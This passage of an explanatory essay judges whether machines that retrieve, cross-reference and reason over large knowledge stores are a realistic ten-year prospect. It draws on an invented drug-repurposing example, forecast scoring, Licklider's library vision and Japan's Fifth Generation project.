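# Machines that cross-reference and reason over large stores of knowledge: is a ten-year timeline realistic?

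## What the prediction claims and how to test it

Since the 1960s, researchers, governments and companies have predicted machines that search a large store of recorded knowledge, connect what they find and draw conclusions from it. The store may be a library, the web, a company's files or a database of facts. The predicted date is often about ten years away. In 2026, the prediction is mostly about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

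The prediction is hard to judge until its terms are defined. "Cross-reference and reason over knowledge" covers several kinds of work, and a machine can be good at one and bad at another. "Can" is also ambiguous. It might mean only that a machine passes an exam, or it might mean that a doctor could safely act on the machine's answers without looking anything up, which is a much stronger claim.

### One question, three operations

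For example, a researcher at a drug company might ask such a machine whether any approved drug acts on a protein that a later paper links to another disease. Companies want to know because they can sometimes give an old drug a new use, which is called drug repurposing.

Suppose the answer is yes, as in this invented example. In 2011 a regulator approved an asthma drug called orvatine, and the approval documents describe how it blocks a protein called Q7. In 2024 a team of kidney specialists reported that patients with scarred kidneys have too much of a protein the team called scarrin. Q7 and scarrin are the same molecule, but no document mentions both orvatine and kidney scarring. To tell the researcher that orvatine may be worth testing on kidney patients, a machine has to retrieve, cross-reference and infer.

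Retrieval means finding the items in the knowledge store that bear on the question. Engineers measure it by precision, the fraction of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the fraction of all the relevant documents that the search returns. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a ranked list of 25 documents, 9 of them relevant. The top ten include five relevant documents, so precision is 5/10 and recall is 5/9. A reader who wants all nine has to go through all 25. Five relevant documents out of ten is fine for browsing, but it may be useless for the drug question, which depends on two particular documents. If the kidney paper is ranked twenty-fifth and the machine stops at ten, no later step can make up for the missing paper.

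Such a loss usually happens because the searcher and the writer used different words. A search engine that matches words will miss every paper about "scarrin" if the search is for "Q7". The problem is especially bad in biology. *Beyond blast*, a guide to searching for protein families, warns that proteins often have so many aliases that a search on any one of them is incomplete. In its example, search engines often fail to recognise one family's alias, "GTP cyclohydrolase I type 2", shorten it to "GTP cyclohydrolase" and return papers about different enzymes. Nothing in the results shows the searcher that the right papers are missing.

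Cross-referencing means recognising when items from different sources concern the same thing, combining them and settling conflicts between them. A machine may have both orvatine documents and still treat Q7 and scarrin as two proteins. It may also make the opposite mistake and merge things that merely share a name. *Getting Started in Text Mining* gives the example of "fat", which is the official symbol of one human gene and an alternative symbol for another. Researchers associate one of the two with tumour suppression and bipolar disorder, and the other with atherosclerosis and insulin resistance. A machine that pools the research on both genes will find many false connections.

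Papers can also conflict. Suppose a second team measured scarrin in 2025 and found normal levels in kidney patients. A person or machine then has to ask whether that team studied an earlier stage of the disease, used a worse test or had too few patients. Counting the papers on each side won't resolve the conflict, particularly if three of the papers on one side report the same patients.

Inference means drawing a conclusion that no single item in the store states. The orvatine answer follows a pattern known from literature-based discovery, which tries to find new hypotheses by combining existing publications. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) describes this pattern as the ABC model. One literature connects A with B, another connects B with C, and nobody has connected A with C, so the link from A to C may be worth exploring.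 In the orvatine case, A is the drug, B is the protein and C is the kidney disease.

The field's classic real example is Don Swanson's proposal of fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) retells it, one set of papers connected Raynaud's with *increased* blood viscosity and another connected fish oil with *reduced* blood viscosity. The inference depends on these directions, which the bare ABC pattern leaves out. Kastrin and colleagues reverse both directions in their retelling, but the argument still favours fish oil because the two errors cancel. If only one direction were reversed, the same reasoning would lead to a treatment that would make patients worse.

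The drug question has this weakness. *Open Targets Platform*, which describes a database for drug discovery, gives the basic rule that if lower activity of a protein protects against a disease, a drug that inhibits the protein may help, and if higher activity protects, a drug that activates it may be better. Orvatine could be harmful even if every fact in both documents is true. It looks promising because it blocks Q7 and kidney patients have too much Q7, but the body may be making the extra Q7 to limit the scarring, in which case blocking it would do harm. *Exploring common mechanisms of adverse drug reactions and disease phenotypes* acknowledges the same problem in its own network analysis, where a drug that targets a protein tied to a disease might induce the disease or treat it, and the network alone isn't enough to tell which.

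Even a perfect machine should conclude only that a drug is worth testing, because a chain of published findings yields a candidate and only an experiment can establish that the candidate works. A machine that concludes "orvatine treats kidney scarring" has made an error of inference even if orvatine later turns out to treat it. All these failures look alike from the outside, because each produces a fluent paragraph that either names a drug or reports that no such drug exists. The chance of at least one error grows with every step needed to answer a question.

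### Language models, context windows and embeddings

Most current attempts to answer such questions are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. They then train it on questions with answers and other instructions, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. The model learns many facts in training, but not those found only in a company's private files or in papers published later.

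A language model can be given missing documents through its context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at one time, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for most current Claude models. The guide also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

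A million tokens is enough for several long novels but only a tiny part of a scientific literature. *Getting Started in Text Mining* counted almost 112,000 results for the single word "fat" in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. If an abstract runs to 250 tokens (a guess), the abstracts alone would come to 28 million tokens, enough to fill the window 28 times, so there has to be some way of choosing what goes in.

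Embeddings help a search system choose which documents to return. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related meanings get lists that are close together. The two models in OpenAI's embedding guide produce lists of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. A search system can compute embeddings for all its documents in advance, then compute one for each question and return the documents with the nearest embeddings. This eases the vocabulary problem, since a passage about scarrin may be near a question about Q7 even if they share no words. The problem of direction remains, because "orvatine blocks Q7" and "orvatine activates Q7" are about the same subject, and a measure of relatedness can easily place them close together.

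In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents for a question, places them in the language model's context window and has the model answer from them. The orvatine question may need two rounds of this, because the system has to identify the protein from the approval documents before it can search for the kidney paper.

### Three levels of success

Suppose a company builds a machine for questions like this one and announces that it works. The weakest claim this could be is one about test performance, meaning that the machine does well on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. For example, it might correctly answer 90 of 100 drug questions with known answers.

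A stronger claim is that the machine is a product in ordinary use. People who did not help build it ask it their own questions at work, and they keep using it because it saves them time. They still check the answers that matter. For example, a pharmacologist who gets the answer "orvatine" from the machine checks both documents before she tells her boss.

The strongest claim is that people will act on the machine's answers without redoing the work, and will be right to, because errors will be rare and mild enough for the purpose. Unchecked use alone doesn't show that the machine is reliable, because people also skip checking out of haste. The acceptable error rate depends on the stakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects the standards that engineers use where failures kill people. One industrial standard requires the probability of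 a dangerous failure to stay below 1 in 100,000, and the American aviation regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A machine that suggests drugs for further testing doesn't need to be that reliable, but one used to choose a patient's dose needs to be right much more often than 90 times out of 100.

A machine can pass the test and still be too unreliable to use without checking its answers, partly because tests are small. A machine that is wrong 3% of the time will get a perfect score on 100 questions about one time in twenty (0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05).

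Tests can also differ from the work they are meant to represent. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) borrows two terms from psychology: construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and ecological validity, which is whether it is relevant to real settings. A drug benchmark needs questions with known answers, so the people writing it will tend to pick cases where the drug exists and the literature is tidy. Researchers will often ask about a disease for which there is no such drug, and the right answer is then "none found". A machine can score very well on the benchmark without ever having had to give that answer.

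The average score hides a further difference. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy can't separate a machine that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Their measure of consistency asks a machine each of *T* questions several times over and computes

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which it gets a given question right. Take a steady machine that always gets the same 90 questions right and the same 10 wrong. Every *p* is 1 or 0, so C is 1. Now take an erratic machine that gets each question right in nine runs out of ten. Every *p* is 0.9, and C is 0.8², or 0.64. Both machines score 90% on the benchmark. If the steady machine's ten failures all involve proteins with more than one name, its users can learn to check those cases and trust the rest. With the erratic machine there is nothing to learn, and they have to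 check everything.

A machine could compensate for being erratic by reporting low confidence in the answers it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure whether stated confidence matches the success rate, for example whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also measure how severe the failures are, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as one error each. A benchmark that reports only the percentage correct doesn't measure how well confidence matches success or how severe the failures are.

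### What a ten-year timeline has to state

The forecast "Machines will soon be able to reason over the world's knowledge, perhaps within ten years" can't be proved wrong. To be testable, it has to give a start date, a level of success and a probability. For example, a forecast made in October 2026 could give a 30% chance that by October 2036 most hospital pharmacists will rely, without checking, on a machine's answers to questions about which drugs act on which proteins. A survey could test this, though people might still disagree about what counts as "most".

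Without a start date, the ten years begin again whenever somebody repeats the forecast. Without a defined level of success, an enthusiast can cite benchmark results, a sceptic can cite performance in hospitals, and both can claim to have been right. People most often resent having to give a probability, but without one a failed forecast is impossible to interpret. A miss needs explaining if the forecaster gave 95%, but not if the forecaster gave 20%.

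Forecasters often summarize their probabilities as a single date, the median forecast. For one person, this is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose she gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2060. Her median is 2036. A colleague who gives 10% by 2034, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2038 has the same median but is much surer of the timing, so readers can learn little from the median alone about how sure a forecaster is. For a group, the median forecast is the middle one when the individual forecasts are put in order. If five people answer 2029, 2032, 2036, 2050 and "never", the group's median is 2036, but their average can't be computed because "never" is not a date.

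The usual way to score probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between the forecast and what happened, squaring it and averaging over all forecasts. In today's version for yes-or-no questions, with *f* for the probability given and *o* for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the Brier score is the average of (f − o)². Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scores are twice as large.)

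Suppose a confident forecaster gives an event a 90% probability and a cautious one gives it 60%. If the event happens, the confident forecaster scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the cautious one scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.81 and 0.36. The last two columns of the table show their average scores if each gives that same probability to ten different events.

| Probability given | Event happens | Event does not happen | 6 of 10 events happen | 9 of 10 events happen |
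|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Confidence improves a forecaster's score if it is justified. The confident forecaster beats the cautious one when more than three quarters of the events happen, but when only six in ten do, she does worse than somebody who answers 50% to everything. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Forecasters also can't game the score by misstating their real opinions. If the true chance of an event is *p*, the expected score for a forecast *f* is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*.

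Brier could check rain forecasts every day. Someone who makes a single ten-year forecast about machines waits a decade for one outcome, and even a score of 0.01 might be luck. She can add smaller claims that come due earlier, such as a 70% chance that some machine will answer 95 of the 100 drug questions correctly by the end of 2028.

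## Licklider's library of the year 2000

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run American military research during the war, published a magazine article about an imaginary machine called the memex. It was a desk with screens, a keyboard and a large store of microfilm for its owner's books, letters and notes. The owner could put two documents side by side and link them with a keystroke, and a series of links made a trail. In Bush's example, a man wonders why Turkish archers had a better bow than the English in the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history book, adds a note of his own and branches off into textbooks on elasticity. Years later he can run through the trail again, or copy it for a friend's memex. The machine would bring back any document or trail very quickly, but its owner had to decide which documents to cross-reference.

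### The partnership of 1960

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had studied human communication at Harvard and MIT, wanted to hand more of this work to a computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) described a partnership in which people set the goals, propose hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer does the routine work in between. His evidence was a record he had kept of his own working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, and far longer finding information than digesting it. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make their results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

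Licklider admitted that one man's diary is weak evidence, but the example is a good one. One name stood for six different quantities, the reverse of the Q7 and scarrin problem, and somebody had to notice the difference before combining them.

Licklider expected computers to play only a secondary role in recognising what was relevant. People would remember that somebody had done relevant work in about 1947, and roughly which journals might have printed it. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, draw the graphs and answer questions.

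Licklider wanted a memory that a computer could search by name or by pattern without reading it from end to end. One design he liked was the "trie" of the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, which stores a name one character at a time, each with the address of the next. To look up "Egan, J. P.", the computer goes from E to G to A to N and so on, and all names that begin alike share the start of the path. If it finds no entry for J. P., it can go back a step or two and pick up "Egan, James". This helps when two records give the same name in slightly different forms, but not with Q7 and scarrin, which start with different letters.

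Licklider also thought that computers would never hold the scientific literature itself. Storing any appreciable part of it would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars. He expected computers to store the numerical data and the citations, and people to keep reading books. He was much too cautious about storage, since a billion bits is about 125 megabytes, which takes up less than a fifth of a compact disc.

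### Dates for machine intelligence

The best-known date in Licklider's 1960 paper came from a study group on the future research needs of the US Air Force. The group estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Read literally, this means machines would take over between 1975 and 2465. He gave no probability for any part of that range, and its upper end was beyond the lifetime of anyone alive in 1960.

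The Air Force group did commit itself to a year, 1980, but its standard, solving problems of military significance, is too loose to grade. In *Licklider 1960*, a blog post that checks the paper's predictions, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) doubted that machines had met the standard even 64 years on, because people still made the military decisions. But the wording also fits a missile's guidance computer, which solves a problem of military significance, and missiles had those well before 1980.

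Licklider was more specific about speech. He thought a useful partnership would need a machine that recognised about 2,000 spoken words, half of them basic English and half technical terms. Experts agreed that nobody could build one in 1960, but he reported that several organisations would gladly promise one in five years, provided people spoke clearly, as if dictating, and without unusual accents. Two or three years earlier the expected wait had been ten or fifteen years, but researchers now hoped computers would speed up the study of speech.

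Karpathy puts the true figure at 62 years, counting to when speech recognition became good enough for casual use. That is a harder task than the one Licklider described. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling NaturallySpeaking, which took continuous dictation with a vocabulary many times larger than 2,000 words. By Licklider's standard, the wait was at most 37 years. His estimate was still badly wrong, but 25 years of the error Karpathy finds come from using a stricter standard.

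Licklider's forecast for libraries was more accurate. He wrote that it was reasonable to envision, in 10 or 15 years (1970 to 1975), a "thinking center" that combined a library with better information retrieval and the functions of the human-computer partnership he proposed. Wide-band lines would connect the centers to one another, and leased lines would connect them to their users. In 1971 the US National Library of Medicine opened MEDLINE, which let staff at medical libraries search references to journal articles from distant terminals. MEDLINE did none of the thinking Licklider envisioned, but it opened within his forecast period and held the citations he had expected computers to store.

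### A study with the year 2000 as its target

The Council on Library Resources gave Licklider the chance to work out the library in detail. The Ford Foundation had set up the Council in 1956 because research libraries were overwhelmed by new publications. The Council asked a group of scientists and executives, among them Edwin Land of Polaroid, how to explore the library of the future. Their answers differed, but they all advised the Council to find the right man, and more and more of them named Licklider. He was then at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. CLIR's *1962*, a short history from the Council's successor, gives the firm's grant as $162,258, the largest the Council awarded that fiscal year.

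In 1962 the Council supported an exhibit on the "push-button library" at the Seattle world's fair, which more than half a million people visited. According to CLIR, traditional librarians resented the machines, machine enthusiasts thought them trivial, and the public was more interested in the microfilm equipment. The Council concluded that the road to such a library would be "long, slow and expensive" and that the book was in no foreseeable danger.

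The study ran from November 1961 to November 1963. Licklider left in October 1962 for a post at the Department of Defense, and a colleague, John Swets, directed the second year. MIT Press published the results as a book in 1965. *Procognitive Systems* (Smith, 2015), a paper for the book's fiftieth anniversary, traces its history from the Council's decision to fund the work, through the early reviews, to its later influence.

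In *Libraries of the Future*, Licklider called 2000 a planning target date; he did not predict that the new library would exist by then. The Council had suggested the year, and his team adopted it at the outset as the meaning of "future". He liked the date because it was remote enough for the team to ask what people would want from recorded knowledge without worrying about the computers of 1961. He had no doubt that very great advances were possible by 2000, but thought they would depend on the goals that societies set. He expected a strong effort to produce early results that made later work easier, so that progress sped up, and neglect to leave the goals as remote as ever.

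This would be worthless as a forecast, since no outcome could count against it. If the library had failed to appear, Licklider could have replied that societies hadn't tried hard enough. It is more useful as a plan because it describes what the finished system should do, and later readers can compare that description with what people built.

Licklider thought the trouble with existing libraries was the book. He considered the printed page superb for displaying information, since it is light, cheap and easy to read at one's own speed. But pages bound into books become heavy and hide the part the reader wants. He rated books as only fair for storing information and poor for retrieving it. Above all, a book is passive. It can't compare its figures with those in another book, so the reader has to do all such work.

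Licklider proposed to replace the book with a device that would send information without moving paper and also process it. Readers would specify the procedures, watch them run and revise them if the results were wrong. He called this a "procognitive system", for advancing and applying knowledge. Its basic items would be facts, concepts and ideas instead of documents. To decide what belonged in it, the team asked whether somebody could rephrase the material without significant loss. By that test they kept almost all of science and technology, most of history, medicine and law, and the records of business and government. They left out works of art and most literature.

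Titles, abstracts, indexes and the page would survive as ways of organising and showing information. The shelves, the card catalogue and the check-out desk would disappear, because libraries needed them only for handling books.

### What programs could answer in the 1960s

A system built on facts needs programs that can answer questions from them, and a few existed. BASEBALL, which researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described in 1961, answered typed questions about one season of American League games. Given "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?", the program turned the sentence into a list with the team, month and day filled in and the place left blank. It then searched its table of games for a matching entry and returned the place. It could also count games, but it couldn't handle questions with subordinate clauses or words such as "most" or "highest".

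By 1964, the MIT computer scientist Bertram Raphael, who belonged to Licklider's research group, had written a program called SIR that could infer facts as well as look them up. A user typed in simple sentences, which SIR matched against a small set of patterns and stored as relations between words. From the facts that John is a boy, that every boy is a person, that a person has two arms, that each arm has one hand and that a hand has five fingers, it inferred that John has ten fingers, which no single sentence had stated.

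Neither BASEBALL nor SIR could read a library. People had to prepare BASEBALL's table and write every sentence given to SIR in a form the program could accept. Scientific papers don't come in that form, and a person who rewrote them all as simple sentences would have to do most of the cross-referencing in the process. Both programs were demonstrations, and their success on a few chosen questions was weaker evidence than a score on a modern benchmark.

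### The vision in 2000 and in 2026

Brenner (1993), a specialist in information retrieval, predicted in *Who Knows What the Year 2000 Will Bring?* that there would be little meaningful progress by 2000 on the interface between people and retrieval systems, because progress in the field had always taken twice as long as anyone predicted. He added that he hoped to "eat crow".

Brenner was partly wrong. By 2000 anyone with an internet connection could type a few words into a web search engine and get a ranked list of pages within seconds, without training or a librarian's help. But the user still had to guess which words the right page would contain, and then read the pages to find the answer. If "meaningful progress" meant a system that understood a question, Brenner was right, but he didn't define the term, so his prediction can be judged either way.

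Retrieval was the only part of Licklider's system in ordinary use in 2000. Readers could cross-reference works through web links, which work much like Bush's trails, and citation indexes, which list the later papers that cite a given one. Both record connections that an author has already made. Only specialised programs performed inference, using facts and rules that people had entered.

By 2026, people use research agents at work. These are language models that search, read and search again before writing a report, and they attempt all three operations on ordinary documents. The table gives a grade for each operation at the two dates.

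| Operation | Year | Test performance | Ordinary use | Reliance without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 2000 | Yes | Yes | Only to find a known document |
| Retrieval | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Only to find a known document |
| Cross-referencing | 2000 | Narrow tasks | Links and citation indexes | No |
| Cross-referencing | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Inference | 2000 | Narrow tasks | Specialised programs | Only for narrow, fixed tasks |
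| Inference | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not in general |

The entries for retrieval call for less than full reliance because, as in the drug example, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that nothing exists.

Nobody in the 1960s could have built the 2026 systems, even with unlimited money for programmers. Karpathy points out that the AI programs Licklider cited relied on knowledge that people wrote by hand as logic, whereas language models need very fast computers and trillions of tokens of digitised text. These models learn partly from the literature that Licklider thought too expensive to store.

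He also thought that language might be the most serious obstacle to the partnership. He observed that people give each other goals but had to give a computer every step. A person leaving Boston for Los Angeles, for example, doesn't start with a complete list of turns. A user in 2026 can ask a research agent to compare six experiments without specifying the steps.

Licklider's design left people to evaluate the results, so he was aiming at the level of ordinary use with checking. By that standard his library exists, about a quarter of a century after the target date. Checking can still take up much of the time that the machine saves. If an agent misses one of the six definitions of speech-to-noise ratio, its graph will look just as neat, and the user has to go back to the six papers to find the mistake.

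## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer. The planners called it the fifth generation because engineers counted four earlier ones, from machines with vacuum tubes to machines with thousands of transistors on a chip. In April 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the project. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the main function of future computers as "logical inference using knowledgebases". A knowledge base stores knowledge as formal statements that a program can reason over directly.

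Licklider had described what a library could do by 2000 if societies made the effort. ICOT's promise is much easier to assess because it had a start date, a budget and ten years.

### The targets

At a conference in Tokyo that October, the planners gave numerical targets for most parts of the system. An inference machine would perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. A knowledge-base machine would hold 100 to 1,000 gigabytes and retrieve whatever a question required within a few seconds. (The text of a large encyclopedia takes up less than one gigabyte.) A question-answering system would have a vocabulary of at least 5,000 words and at least 10,000 rules of inference. A translation program would have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and get 90% of its output right, with people correcting the rest.

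The deadline was vaguer than the numbers. ICOT promised a prototype by the end of the project, but the logic programmer David Warren (1982) described it in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* as a plan to develop highly innovative computers for the 1990s. By Warren's description, a supporter could have waited until 1999 before admitting failure.

Western readers heard a bigger promise from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had built some of the first expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. He and the writer Pamela McCorduck wrote a book about the Japanese plan. In a magazine version, *The fifth generation* (1984), they told Americans to expect computers that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, draw inferences and make decisions. They wrote that the designers meant to raise the productivity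 of professionals and clerks "by orders of magnitude", which is at least a hundredfold, and that Japan might have an unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world by the middle of the 1990s.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck called the project a gamble with better odds than it seemed to have, but they gave no probability. They were also arguing for the United States to start its own programme at once. American companies set up a research consortium in response, and the Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent machines, according to a June 1992 *New York Times* story reproduced in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* by the economist Thayer Watkins.

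### Four rules and a query

ICOT built everything on logic programming. In most programming languages, a programmer writes a list of instructions for the computer to carry out in order. In a logic programming language such as Prolog, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out which of them to combine to answer a question. Hidenori Itoh, in *Research and development on knowledge base systems at ICOT*, gave this example in 1986 (slightly simplified here):

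```
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).
parent(X, Y)   :- father(X, Y).
parent(X, Y)   :- mother(X, Y).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", the comma between conditions means "and", and the capital letters stand for anybody. The second line therefore means that X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is an ancestor of Y. Suppose the database also holds two facts, father(taro, hanako) and mother(hanako, ken), and a user wants to know whose ancestor Taro is:

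```
?- ancestor(taro, Y).
```

The program starts with the first rule and looks for someone whose parent is Taro. Under the third rule a father is a parent, so the first fact gives it Hanako. To find more answers, the program tries the second rule with Hanako as Z and looks for someone whose ancestor is Hanako. No fact lists her as a father, so the third rule fails here, but the fourth rule and the second fact lead to Ken. Neither fact mentions both Taro and Ken, so this is inference in the sense defined earlier. The same four lines can also answer the reverse question of who Ken's ancestors are.

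ICOT used only Horn rules, which can have many conditions but only one conclusion. Itoh explains that this made processing efficient. But Horn rules can't express some ordinary knowledge. For example, a Horn rule can't conclude that a patient has either measles or rubella without specifying which.

A logical inference is the application of one rule or fact to one goal, and engineers measured the machines' speed in logical inferences per second. Compute! (1983), a magazine for home computer owners, reported that the big computers of the day performed at most 100,000 per second. ICOT was thus aiming for machines 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast.

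### What ICOT built

In the first stage, which ended in 1984, ICOT built a personal computer for logic programming called PSI and a separate database machine called DELTA. PSI did the reasoning but had to fetch its facts from DELTA over a local network. Itoh reports that the many commands and replies sent over this narrow channel hurt the whole system's performance.

The second stage moved from one processor to many. *Multi-PSI*, an ICOT fact sheet, describes a prototype that reused the PSI processor and needed only a new network controller. ICOT's researchers used it to develop a parallel language, KL1, and an operating system, PIMOS. In Prolog, a program that reaches a dead end automatically goes back and tries another rule. Coordinating this across hundreds of processors is awkward, so a KL1 program commits to one rule whose opening conditions hold and drops the others. Programmers who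 needed to search through alternatives in KL1 had to write the search themselves.

In the last stage, the companies built five different parallel inference machines, or PIMs. The largest, PIM/p, had 512 processors, and *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists 256 each for PIM/m and PIM/c. ICOT's claim of about 1,000 processors is a total for all the machines.

The best source for the machines' speed is *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), which reports 150 million logical inferences per second, within the planned range. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992) also counted the target as met in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. He gives the target as 100 million and credits parallel processing with reaching it. The 150 million figure is about 1,500 times the best figure in *Compute!* and 15% of the planners' upper figure of 1 billion.

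ICOT's own figure, given in *What is PIM?*, is higher, at about 250 million for a full PIM/p. This looks like the speed of one processor (300,000 to 600,000) multiplied by 512. The test program, "append", joins two lists and involves no search, and real problems rarely keep 512 processors busy all the time.

The project cost 54.15 billion yen, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). That is little more than half the announced government funding, which Feigenbaum and McCorduck had reported as $450 million, or nearly 100 billion yen at the 1981 rate of about 220 yen to the dollar. The cost in dollars, $416.54 million, was close to the announced sum because the yen rose sharply in the 1980s.

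The applications disappointed even the project's supporters. ICOT listed a legal reasoning system, a program generator and work on biological databases, and said that some of these performed well enough for practical use. Parallel processing made its test problems run dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. But Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that ICOT had demonstrated its applications without deploying any of them. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, thought the applications showed that the approach was practical but not that it was superior. He attributed this partly to a lack of time, but mainly to the "artificial setup" in which ICOT had developed them. He thought the people who needed an application should build it where they needed it.

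The project reached its speed target, but this was a limited kind of test performance, because inferences per second don't measure whether the conclusions are true or useful. It didn't produce a product in ordinary use, so there was nothing for anyone to rely on unchecked. ICOT's list of achievements doesn't include a machine that could hold a conversation or understand speech and pictures.

Other rule-based programs were in ordinary use in Japan at the time. *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1994) describes visits to 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 by an American panel that Feigenbaum chaired. One of its cases was an expert system at Sekisui, a maker of prefabricated houses. The company credited the system with saving about $8 million a year, according to the Stanford University News Service. Japanese companies were willing to buy machine reasoning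 if it did work they already needed done.

Feigenbaum and Shrobe write that the computer makers became disenchanted with ICOT's work because few applications appealed to customers and its language was outside the mainstream. Mark Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, pointed out that a buyer would have to rewrite existing programs in KL1 unless ICOT made it work alongside other languages. The special hardware was a further obstacle. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had observed that computers doubled in power every two years on average, which makes ordinary machines 32 times as powerful over a ten-year project. A company that bought a PIM would have missed those gains unless the makers kept redesigning it.

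### Why speed was not enough

Reasoning gets harder very quickly as the chain of steps gets longer. The ancestor query was easy because only one or two rules applied at any point. With 10,000 rules, many more might apply. Suppose that ten rules apply at every step and the machine has no way to identify which of them leads to the answer. It must then try up to 10 paths for a one-step chain, 100 for two steps and 10ⁿ for *n* steps. The table shows how long it would take to try them all if each path took only one inference, which is a generous assumption.

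| Steps in the chain | Paths | At 100,000 inferences per second | At 150 million | At 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10⁸ | 17 minutes | 0.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 12 | 10¹² | 116 days | 1.9 hours | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 317 years | 77 days | 12 days |

A machine ten times as fast can handle one more step in the same time. ICOT's 1,500-fold improvement over the computers of 1983 therefore allowed about three more steps. Reaching the top of the planned range would have added less than one further step.

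Real problems are usually easier than this, because a good program doesn't try every rule. If the machine could tell which two of the ten rules were promising at each step, a 15-step chain would have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, paths, and a computer from 1983 could try them all in a third of a second. Narrowing the search this way would save far more time than all of ICOT's hardware. Itoh planned to guide the search with "meta-knowledge", meaning knowledge about how to use the other knowledge, though somebody had to supply that too. His group had begun to investigate it by 1986.

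Speed doesn't help at all if a fact is missing. The orvatine question from the first section needs only one rule:

```
candidate(Drug, Disease) :- blocks(Drug, Protein), raised(Protein, Disease).
```

Given the facts blocks(orvatine, q7) and raised(scarrin, kidney_scarring), the program will almost instantly return the wrong answer, that there is no candidate, because q7 and scarrin are different symbols. As with SIR in the 1960s, a person would have to do the cross-referencing first.

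ICOT did work on one part of cross-referencing, settling conflicts between new and existing knowledge. Itoh describes three ways of adding an expert's knowledge to a knowledge base. The system could assume the knowledge base was right and accept only what agreed with it, assume the expert was right and revise the knowledge base, or go back and forth between the two until they were consistent. In 1986 this worked for facts but not yet for rules. It also couldn't show which side was right, since both could agree and be wrong.

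The larger difficulty was getting knowledge into the machines. Itoh defines knowledge acquisition as obtaining knowledge from experts and putting it into a form a computer can process. People had to do most of this by hand, which was slow and expensive. The biggest stores he mentions are a thesaurus of about a million words and a dictionary of about half a million. These would fill perhaps a few tens of megabytes, thousands of times less than the low end of the planned range, 100 gigabytes. Itoh admits that existing methods worked to some extent when knowledge was limited, but that a large shared knowledge base often raised different problems.

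### The case for calling it a success

By June 1992, newspapers were calling the project a failure. In the story that Watkins reproduces, ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, complained that critics had found him too reckless ten years earlier and now blamed him for missing "such grand goals". His supporters replied that ICOT had met its engineering goals and trained a generation of computer scientists.

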